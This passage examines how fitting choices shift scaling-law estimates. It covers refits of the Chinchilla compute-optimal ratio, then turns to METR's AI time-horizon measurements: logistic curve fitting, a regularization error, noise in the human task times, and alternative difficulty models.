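Even with a good search, the analyst must decide which runs to include and what to assume about the exponents. Czech and colleagues also fitted the formula to the 217 recovered Chinchilla runs that used fewer than 10^21 operations. Their exponent for the best model size was 0.57 with squared errors in the loss, and 0.56 with either squared errors in its logarithm or a Huber loss. The choice of error measure made little difference here, but all three results are above the 0.51 that Besiroglu's team found with a somewhat different set of runs and its own error measure.

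*Neural Scaling Universality* argues on theoretical grounds that α and β are both one third for current language models, and fits only the remaining constants. For the Chinchilla data, this gives a best ratio of 36.4 tokens per parameter, with a stated uncertainty of 2.1, a range far above 20. Like any interval calculated with fixed exponents, this one doesn't account for error in them.

The table applies the constants from each fit to Gopher's budget.

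| Fit | Exponent for N | Best size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.45 | 32 billion | 93 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.46 | 40 billion | 59 |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | 0.50 | 51 billion | 36 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.51 | 72 billion | 18 |
| Czech and colleagues, 217 runs, squared errors | 0.57 | 124 billion | 6 |

The recommended sizes differ almost fourfold, but by Besiroglu's formula the final losses of all five language models would be within 0.007 of one another. Loss varies so little near the best size that small changes in the fit can shift the recommended size a lot. For the same reason, a wrong choice wastes less compute than the table might suggest. By the same formula, even the 32-billion-parameter choice would waste only about a fifth of the budget.

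The uncertainty also grows as the fits are extrapolated further beyond the data. At 10^21 operations, near the top of the range that the runs cover, Besiroglu's fit gives about 22 tokens per parameter and Czech's gives about 14. At Gopher's budget, which is 576 times larger, they give about 18 and 6. Besiroglu's team found that ratios from 4 to 40 were consistent with its fit at budgets of 10^26 operations or more.

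### Which counting errors matter

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* finds, more reassuringly, that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter with each of three sets of parameter counts. The sets differ by up to 15.2% because the counts printed in the 2022 paper did not match the network dimensions listed beside them. A standard formula disagreed with all 50 published counts, by 7.4% on average, while a slightly altered formula reproduced 44 of them. With the standard formula's counts, the best ratio was even a little steadier across compute budgets.

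They then distorted the counts to see which errors would undermine the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor c leaves the exponents unchanged, because A/N^α equals (Ac^α)/(cN)^α. The fitted value of A changes to compensate, and the recommended ratio shifts by the same proportion at every budget. For example, counts that are all 15% too high would turn a ratio of 20 into about 17.

Shifting every parameter count by a fixed number, much as omitting the embeddings did in Kaplan's study, distorts the fit more. When the researchers added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, almost the size of the smallest network, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 while β showed no trend. With β at 0.37, the exponent for the best model size would fall from about 0.65 to 0.43 as α rose. Stretching or squeezing the range of sizes also changed the trend in the ratio, while random errors mostly widened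 the intervals.

The study therefore gives good evidence that no plausible mistake in Chinchilla's parameter counts produced the 20-to-1 ratio. But it changed only the counts. Every fit used Besiroglu's code and the same formula, error measure and selection of runs, so the results are compatible with the wide spread in the table.

### A better fit with a similar answer

The formula could also have the wrong functional form. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, compared it with two flexible methods that assume no particular equation: a small neural network and kernel regression, which predicts each run's loss from the losses of similar runs. They fitted all three to 80% of the recovered Chinchilla runs and used them to predict the losses of the other 20%, repeating this with 20 random splits. Both flexible methods had nearly half the formula's squared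 error on the held-out runs.

They also found that the formula wrongly assumes β is the same for language models of every size. When they fitted a separate curve for each size, β mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. The separate curves matched the data much better, as expected with so many more constants to adjust.

Even so, the recommended split between parameters and tokens hardly changed. The neural network's predictions imply that the best model size grows as C^0.48, compared with C^0.51 for the formula fitted to the same runs. For a budget 1,000 times larger, the network would recommend 28 times as many parameters and the formula 35 times as many. So roughly equal growth in parameters and tokens is not an artifact of the formula, even though the formula describes the individual losses imperfectly. However, cross-validation on random divisions of the runs gives no reason to trust a flexible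 method more than the formula at a budget hundreds of times larger, where no equation constrains the flexible method's predictions.

### What papers leave out

Few scaling studies have been scrutinized this closely, and many don't report enough for anyone to try. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found that nearly half did not describe their curve fitting, and 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or computation. Of the papers that reported the number of data points behind each scaling law, most had fewer than 50. Most papers did not test their law meaningfully, for instance by predicting the loss of a larger language model.

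To see how much the missing details matter, the survey team varied them one at a time on three sets of training runs, including their own. The choice of runs had a strong effect. At budgets above 10^22 operations, the best ratio of tokens to parameters came out below 18 when they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. Leaving out the largest language models also shifted the ratio considerably. Changing the error measure had a smaller effect, but the recommended amounts of data still varied widely. Many of the optimizers they tried reached similar solutions. The formula from Kaplan's 2020 paper, which combines model size and data differently, gave an absurd optimal training set of a single token however they fitted it. They suspect this is partly because the 2020 paper reports so little about its procedure.

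The survey of scaling-law papers proposes a checklist of details to report, from the equation and the parameter counts to the optimizer and its starting values. The checklist would help, but it might not have exposed the mistake in the Chinchilla fit. The survey credits Hoffmann's paper with reporting its optimizer, its error measure and its method of choosing starting values. But a reader would usually need the code to learn whether the program added the errors or averaged them, and most of the surveyed papers did not provide their code.

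## How the logistic curve shapes a time-horizon estimate

METR's time horizons come from a simpler equation than the Chinchilla formula, with only two constants for each AI system, the 50% horizon and the slope of the curve. The fitting program estimates both together, so an AI system's results on one-minute tasks can change its estimated ability on tasks that take a person a day.

METR's current public results use the enlarged set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. For tasks that nobody tried or nobody finished, a researcher usually estimates the time.

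### Two horizons from one curve

METR fits its logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), to each AI system's results separately, with t as the human time, h as the 50% horizon and β as the slope. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. Then 1 + (t/h)^β must equal 1.25, so (t/h)^β is one quarter and

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A curve with a 50% horizon h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. A curve with an h of 9 hours and a β of 1 has a shorter 50% horizon but a longer 80% horizon, at 2.25 hours.

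| Human time of the task | Predicted success, h = 12 hours, β = 0.6 | Predicted success, h = 9 hours, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 69% |
| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 23% |

The curves cross at just under six hours, where both predict 61% success. They differ by only a few percentage points between four and nine hours, so an analyst would need many tasks of those lengths to tell them apart. The largest gap is at 30 hours, the upper limit of METR's tasks.

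The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 study, explains in a January 2026 note for METR that an AI system can improve on tasks it rarely solves and end up with a lower 80% horizon. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, so it reaches 80% at a shorter task length.

### How failures on easy tasks raise the 50% horizon

The fitting program searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each result adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it, and the program minimizes the total. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% adds 0.69. With h at 12 hours and β at 1, the curve gives a failure on a one-minute task a probability of 1 in 721, so one such failure adds 6.6, as much as nine or ten failures on 12-hour tasks. With β at 0.6, it adds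 4.0. If an AI system fails one of a hundred attempts at one-minute tasks, the flatter curve with β at 0.6 fits those attempts better.

AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and affects the estimate for long tasks. In a logistic fit like METR's, the weighted average success rate that the curve predicts over all the tasks must equal the weighted average that the AI system achieved. A curve that predicts more failures on short tasks must therefore predict more successes on long ones. For a strong AI system, this moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. The data do little to limit this shift, because few tasks are near 30 hours long and none are longer.

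Alexander Barry measured the effect in a March 2026 research note for METR. He took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model that then had the longest measured horizon, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This made the results strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The invented curves in the table are close to these two fits.

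Barry's experiment shows that a quarter of the 12-hour estimate depended on failures at tasks under 15 minutes, which are weak evidence about whether an AI system can do a day's work. The experiment doesn't establish that 9 hours is the right answer. Only Opus 4.6's estimate dropped substantially, probably because its horizon was closest to the end of the task range.

### A penalty that flattened every curve

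Until 3 March 2026, METR's program also contained a mistake that flattened the curves further. Instead of maximizing the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the observed results, it maximized

C × log-likelihood − β²,

with C set to 10. Analysts call such a penalty regularization and often use it to keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. Here it pulled β toward zero, and a β of zero would mean that the length of a task makes no difference to success.

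The flatter curve raised the 50% horizon for strong AI systems, in the same way as failures on easy tasks, but tended to lower it for weak ones. Most of the tasks are longer than GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes, so a flatter curve predicts too many successes on them and has to shift toward shorter tasks to match the average success rate. The penalty generally lowered the 80% horizon for both weak and strong systems.

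Correcting the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent language models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The penalty had also tended to lower the estimates for weak systems and raise them for strong ones, which slightly exaggerated the growth between them. METR left the penalty in the code but made it negligible by raising C to 100,000.

### Eleven other ways to fit the same results

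After finding one mistake, Barry looked for other choices that might change the results. He tried eleven alternatives to the standard fit, most of them meant to make it less sensitive to easy tasks.

Several versions kept the logistic curve but changed how surprising results affect the fit. In one, he multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has at least a 1 in 200 chance of failure, a rate loosely based on research into human reliability. In another, he minimized the squared difference between predicted and observed success. The penalty for a failure on a task where success was predicted to be almost certain is then about four times the penalty where the predicted success rate was 50%, instead of nine or ten times.

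Another version dropped the assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent. GPT-5's results cast doubt on that assumption. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

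Barry also replaced the logistic curve with other shapes, including one that approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly and a Weibull curve, which is used in the study of survival times. Four more methods assumed no particular equation. The simplest took the average success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other language models varied less. For recent language models, alternative curves mostly lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and raised the 80% horizon, by up to 100%, as one would expect if the standard curve is too flat.

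Barry compared how well the methods predict by leaving out one family of tasks at a time. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all the AI systems predicted best. He had tried pulling each system's slope toward the average, and the predictions kept improving as he pulled harder, until all the slopes were the same. With so few tasks, estimating a separate slope for each system apparently added more noise than information. With the shared slope, the estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian used this fit as the baseline for their more flexible curves.

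The Weibull curve, one of the equation-free methods and most of the other logistic fits predicted about equally well. The test supports a shared slope but gives little reason to prefer one shape over another. It also measures accuracy across all the tasks, most of which are much shorter than the horizon of a system like Opus 4.6.

Kwa agrees that a flexible curve that can only fall with task length would be better than the logistic for 80% horizons. METR did not use one because the 80% figure began as a robustness check, there were too few tasks to fit many more constants, and the team wanted a method that outsiders could easily understand. Reproducing the published analysis also takes around 300,000 fits, mostly for the bootstrap, so a slower method would add a lot of computing time.

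If all AI systems share a fixed slope β, h is the only constant left to fit for each system, and the fit sets it so that predicted and observed average success agree. The time horizon is then the system's weighted success rate, converted into human time. One critic on an online forum showed this by computing horizons from overall accuracy and an assumed constant slope, without looking at which tasks each system had passed, and got much the same upward trend. The critic concluded that the horizon may add little to ordinary accuracy. Kwa also describes the horizon as a way of converting benchmark performance into human terms, but considers the conversion useful. Either way, a poor set of tasks or inaccurate human times would make the conversion unreliable.

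### Few tasks at the lengths that matter

The same critic pointed out that the best AI systems of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks, or seven per doubling of length. If tasks are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale and the slope is fixed, passing one more task raises the 50% horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, and passing two raises it by 22%. A developer that happened to train its language model on similar problems could gain that much without any broader improvement.

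Failures on a few tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon came out at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, so a weakness in one subject may have looked like a limit on the length of task the model could complete.

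An extra pass moves the estimate further when an AI system's horizon is near the top of the suite's range of task lengths. If the horizon equals the length of the longest task, half of the curve's fall from 100% to 0% lies beyond any task in the suite, and one more pass moves the estimate about twice as far as it would in the middle of the range. This is one reason for the warning about estimates above 16 hours that METR added along with an early result for Claude Mythos Preview.

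Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR reported that this lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the 95% interval was wide again for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, running from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and says she does not take the 12 hours literally.

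The choice to include or exclude public tasks has a similar effect. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks and asked developers not to train on them. Excluding these tasks is a reasonable precaution, and for most language models it changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%. But Barry found that it lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of machine-learning research tasks on which people typically worked for about eight hours. Opus 4.5 averaged 25% on four of them, and Opus 4.6 more than 95%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. The tasks reward repeated optimization, which Opus 4.6 also did well at elsewhere. Barry therefore thinks the high scores are probably genuine and that the 40% shows how much a few tasks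 can matter. Even if he is right, the 12-hour estimate depends partly on the suite including several long tasks of a kind that Opus 4.6 does well.

### Errors in the human times

The fit treats every human time as exact, but Barry estimates that only 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Averaging several people reduces the error. For researchers' estimates, 80% fall within a factor of four. The problem is worst for long tasks, because METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

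Errors in recorded task times also flatten the curve. Suppose a group of tasks all actually take eight hours, but errors spread their recorded times from four hours to 16. An AI system will do about equally well on the tasks labelled four hours and those labelled 16, so length will seem to matter less than it does. The tasks with the longest recorded times are also the most likely to be overestimated, so a strong system that passes them gets a 50% horizon that is too long. Conversely, a six-hour task recorded as 30 minutes adds failures where the curve predicts success, which lowers the 80% horizon.

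As a check, Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent language models by 10% to 15%. Some were still above eight hours, which suggests that the long horizons were not due to a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths. But since no task in the adjusted data is longer than eight hours, any horizon above that comes entirely from extending the curve.

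Barry's other check was SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but an analyst can add more and watch what happens. He generated 200 data sets at each of several levels of extra noise, refitted the curve to each, and described the average effect as

H(λ) = H(0) × e^(gλ),

where H is the estimated horizon, g is a fitted constant, and λ is the extra noise as a multiple of the noise already present, measured as a variance. The published estimate is H(0). Setting λ to −1 extends the trend backwards to data without errors. For Opus 4.6, one extra dose of noise raised the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.57 on the fitted trend. Dividing 12 hours by 1.57 gives a noise-free estimate of about 7.6 hours.

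The table shows Barry's results for several curves, in hours. The values in the first column follow from the percentage changes he reports.

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | Before SIMEX | After SIMEX | After SIMEX, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

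The correction narrows the gap between these four estimates from a factor of 1.4 to about 15%. The shared slope barely changes, presumably because noise can no longer flatten one system's curve independently of the others. The shared slope and the correction reach similar answers by different methods, which supports both. Combining the correction with the private tasks lowers the estimate to between 5 and 6 hours, around the lower end of the published interval.

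However, SIMEX has serious limits. The analyst must know the size and form of the errors in advance, and the last step extends a trend into a region where no data can exist. Individual simulations also varied widely. With one extra dose of noise, the 95% range of results for Opus 4.6 ran from no change to a 150% increase. Barry could not rule out any reduction in the model's horizon between 0% and 60%.

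Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, adds the more basic objection that SIMEX can't distinguish between two kinds of error. In classical error, the recorded time varies around the true time, as when a task takes eight hours but the person hired to do it happens to be fast. In Berkson error, the true time varies around the recorded one. This can happen when a researcher records eight hours for every task of a certain type, though some take five and others twelve.

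Only classical error exaggerates the longest recorded times. If Berkson errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, success still averages 50% at the correct length, and only the slope is wrong. Adding artificial noise makes the SIMEX curve rise under both kinds of error, so a rising curve doesn't show that a correction is needed. Under Berkson error, SIMEX corrects too much. Zhao calculated the excess for a different quantity, used to study how failure risk changes during a task, and got 5.5% and 9.9% at noise levels that match Barry's. Timings of individual people probably contain mostly classical error, but researchers' estimates, which most of the longest tasks rely on, could contain a good deal of Berkson error.

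Errors in the human times can also make horizons too short. METR uses only successful human attempts, so a task that one person finished in four hours and two others abandoned after eight counts as a four-hour task. Kwa defends this by arguing that people often gave up for irrelevant reasons, but accepts that counting failures would lengthen the measured times. ErnestScribbler counted them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If that adjustment could be multiplied by the SIMEX correction for Opus 4.6, the two would largely cancel, leaving the model's horizon 6% to 18% below the published one.

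ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. This widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%, because independent errors in many tasks partly average out. But an error shared by all the tasks doesn't average out, so if everyone METR timed were faster or slower than the intended professional by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

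### How much the curve matters

METR's researchers and their critics agree on most of the facts about individual horizons. Kwa wrote in January that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5, published as 4 hours and 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, since it often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, while a different curve lowers recent 50% horizons by at most 35%. His numbers support that ranking for 50% horizons, but less well for 80% horizons, which a different curve can double. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty.

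No curve can give a sound estimate of the time horizon at higher levels of reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. If such faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect AI system would never reach 99% success, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

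The growth in horizons over time depends much less on the logistic curve. One forum commenter dropped the curve and estimated success at each task length from tasks of similar length. The interval for each horizon then included every length at which the data could not rule out a 50% success rate. These intervals were somewhat wider, because the method can't use information from much shorter or longer tasks, but the overall trend was similar. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* reached the same conclusion for 18 AI systems with a method that assumes only that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer.

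The trend changes little because it covers a wide range of time horizons. The estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is nearly eight doublings, and cutting the last estimate by 40% removes only about three quarters of a doubling. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every treatment of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

An error that grows with task length could distort the results more. METR may have hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make the longest human times too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data. Most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured times, and Kwa reports a colleague's worry that a consistent error in those estimates could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

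METR's latest assessment, from November 2026, is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks provide results well beyond the 50% point, which the logistic fit for Opus 4.6 lacked. They are also the hardest tasks to time people on, so the more METR has to estimate their lengths, the more its new horizons will depend on how accurate those estimates are.

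## Whether human working time measures difficulty for an AI system

METR's fit makes an assumption about difficulty as well as about the shape of the curve. Written with logarithms, its formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t),

with p, t, h and β as before. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at a 50% chance and about 1.4 at 80%. Every doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. The fit therefore assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In his note for METR, Barry calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for that difficulty.

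### A curve from human time to difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian relaxed the assumption in October 2026, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They started from the logistic fit with one slope for all systems, which had predicted best in Barry's comparison, and replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log t).

Here a is the AI system's ability, b is the shared slope, and f converts human time into difficulty. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. It can bend but never decreases. METR had already tried splines, but they did not beat the simpler fit, probably because METR used a separate spline for each AI system. With a shared spline, the results of all 26 systems help determine one curve.

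Their other approach was an item-response model, a type of statistical model from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together. It gives each task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect.

The two effects vary around zero, so one 20-minute task can be harder than another, and tasks in the same family tend to be unusually hard or easy together. To predict success at a given task length, the analyst averages over this variation in difficulty. The item-response model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of the same task to have the same outcome.

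The fitted f was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. In that range, a longer human time is weak evidence that a task is harder for an AI system.

Suppose difficulty rises by one point per doubling of human time outside the flat stretch and by a tenth of a point inside it. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one then takes 0.33 points of ability, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 3.3. Both gains are tenfold, so they cover the same distance on METR's plot. If AI systems gained a point every four months, the first would take about six weeks and the second 13 months. Horizons inside the flat stretch would also be hard to measure, because an error of 0.2 points in a system's ability would change its horizon fourfold there, but by only 15% elsewhere.

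The estimates changed most for six AI systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's published 95% intervals. The fits nearly coincided for the strongest systems, so the bend hardly affects the horizons of recent ones.

To test the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used two general measures of prediction error and two that evaluate the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The 80% measure penalizes each failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon by 0.8 points and each success on a longer task by 0.2, so an estimate that is too long or too short scores worse. They applied each measure with three ways of weighting the tasks, for a total of twelve scores.

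Both new approaches had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic fit on all twelve. The twelve results are not independent, because every score uses the same runs. For most individual AI systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the systems. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are accurate, so a cluster of tasks with inaccurate times could have produced some of the bend.

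*BRIDGE* (2026), which fitted an item-response model to several benchmarks, instead found that difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time. It estimated that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. Both results can be right, because a straight line can fit a wide range of task lengths well and still miss a flat stretch spanning four doublings of task length. The flat stretch may also be specific to METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, which a straight-line fit would not detect.

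### An ability score labelled in minutes

In the straight-line fit, the logarithm of an AI system's horizon is its ability divided by the shared slope, so ability and horizon are the same measurement on two scales. If f, the function relating human time to difficulty, is curved, the horizon is the human time at which f reaches the system's ability, and its logarithm is no longer proportional to ability.

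Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their item-response model, using two constants chosen to match METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The match was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.996. A high R² is easy to get when the values range from seconds to hours, but the item-response model's own time horizons were visibly further from METR's than the rescaled abilities were.

This happened because METR's fit estimates each AI system's ability from its results on every task, and only some of the tasks lie in the flat stretch. The bend therefore distorts the estimate of overall ability only a little, but it causes more error when the analyst converts that ability into minutes by assuming a straight line. A published rise from 4 to 15 minutes is good evidence of a gain in ability, but weaker evidence about the length of task either system completes half the time. Nguyen and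 Fithian argue that if f really bends, analysts shouldn't call METR's number a time horizon, although it is still a valuable measure of ability. They don't dispute the exponential growth, since the fits don't use release dates.

### Work in which longer tasks are barely harder

Human working time predicts success well on METR's tasks as a whole, but less well in some other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other benchmarks. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis, on the grounds that a horizon would not make sense there, if doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most AI systems. The factor is about 1.8 on METR's own tasks.

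The relationship was strong on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and weak on Video-MME, which asks questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But video length is a poor stand-in for human time, since a person can skip through a long video to find the answer. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. The Video-MME and SWE-Lancer results are therefore stronger evidence against using video length or job price in place of human time than against using human time itself to measure difficulty.

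On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the time people needed to answer a question seemed to predict the results of the weaker GPT-4 Turbo but not those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once an AI system answers most of the questions correctly, its remaining errors may have little to do with how long the questions take people. Time horizons also vary with the kind of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks.

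The strongest challenge to using human time as a measure of difficulty comes from ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. Workers with relevant experience estimated how long each task takes and rated answers from 41 language models. They judged 60% of the answers usable without edits. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of a usable answer by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. In METR's data, the researchers found that the same increase lowered the log-odds of success by 1.08, enough to reduce 60% to 34%. The researchers could not distinguish the effect of task length from zero in 11 of the 22 groups of occupations.

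Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the difference. METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds, but dropping the shortest ones reduced its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think the kind of task matters more. Their design may also have made long tasks easier, because each prompt contained all the necessary information and the language models had to answer in at most 700 words. A job that takes a person two days may be hard mostly because of the searching and consulting, which these prompts made unnecessary.

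A flat curve also makes progress look fast when an analyst measures it in task length. If the log-odds of success rise by g per year and fall by s for each tenfold increase in human time, then

doubling time in years = 0.30 × s/g.

Mertens and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubles every 2.7 months. With the same yearly gain in log-odds but a curve as steep as the one they found in METR's data, the doubling time would be about 11 months. If the slope were close to zero, a tiny improvement would double the horizon. They therefore prefer to report success rates. On 1.5-hour tasks, the best language models' success rate rose from about 60% to above 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

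### Whose working time

Even where longer tasks are reliably harder for AI systems, the horizon depends on whose time the analyst uses. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied 50 problems from a website that records how soon after publication people solve each one. They defined human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times, and AI success fell fairly regularly as human time rose. They then repeated the analysis with other numbers of solvers. The table gives the resulting 50% horizons in hours.

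| Solvers counted | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Five fastest | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Twenty fastest | 17.9 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Fifty fastest | 107 | 37.5 | 44.9 |

The choice even changes the ranking, since Claude is ahead of Gemini with five solvers and behind with twenty. The average human time grows about 12-fold from the first row to the last, but GPT-5.4's horizon grows 40-fold. All three AI systems solve nearly 90% of the problems they attempt. With five solvers, only three or four problems are longer than their horizons, so the fitted curve has little data near the 50% point.

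Fifty solvers is a poor choice because many of them may have started hours or days after publication. METR times people from the start of a task, and its choices matter less. Kwa estimates in his January note for METR that using the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%.

### A typical task or a random one

Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean that an AI system has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of typical difficulty for its length, or an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task picked at random. Moss showed that these two meanings can give very different time horizons.

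Suppose an AI system's chance of success on a typical task is 1/(1 + t/8), where t is the human working time in hours. Its 80% horizon for typical tasks is then two hours. Suppose also that only a third of tasks are typical, while another third are as hard as typical tasks five times longer and the rest are as easy as typical tasks five times shorter. On two-hour tasks, the system succeeds at 80% of the typical ones, 44% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones, which averages 73%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it because a success rate of 80% can rise by at most 20 percentage points but can fall much further. The 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task is therefore only about an hour and a quarter. The 50% horizon is eight hours for both typical and randomly chosen tasks, because the gains and losses cancel at 50%.

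Moss fitted an item-response model to METR's data and found that tasks of similar length varied widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer. As a result, the 80% horizon for typical tasks was roughly ten or more times the 80% horizon for random tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated 21 minutes on typical tasks and less than one minute on random ones, while METR had published about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was reporting success on typical tasks and overstating what a user could expect.

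Kwa replied that METR's curve is already closer to the random-task definition. When METR fits the curve, the data near one hour include every attempt at every task of about that length, even the unusually hard ones. Failures on those hard tasks flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon. For a later system, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical-task horizon was around 110 minutes, METR's published figure was 42 minutes, and Moss's random-task horizon was about five minutes. Moss accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as typical-task success, but doubted that it matched the random-task definition either.

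Barry agreed with Moss that the random-task definition is right. He had used it in his own Bayesian model, and his 80% horizons for recent AI systems were about twice as long as METR's. He suspects the two analyses differ because Moss included tasks whose human times are only researchers' estimates. A task with an underestimated time looks unusually hard for its length, which widens the spread in difficulty. Barry defined his horizon using only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. This removes some of the noise but leaves out most of the longest tasks.

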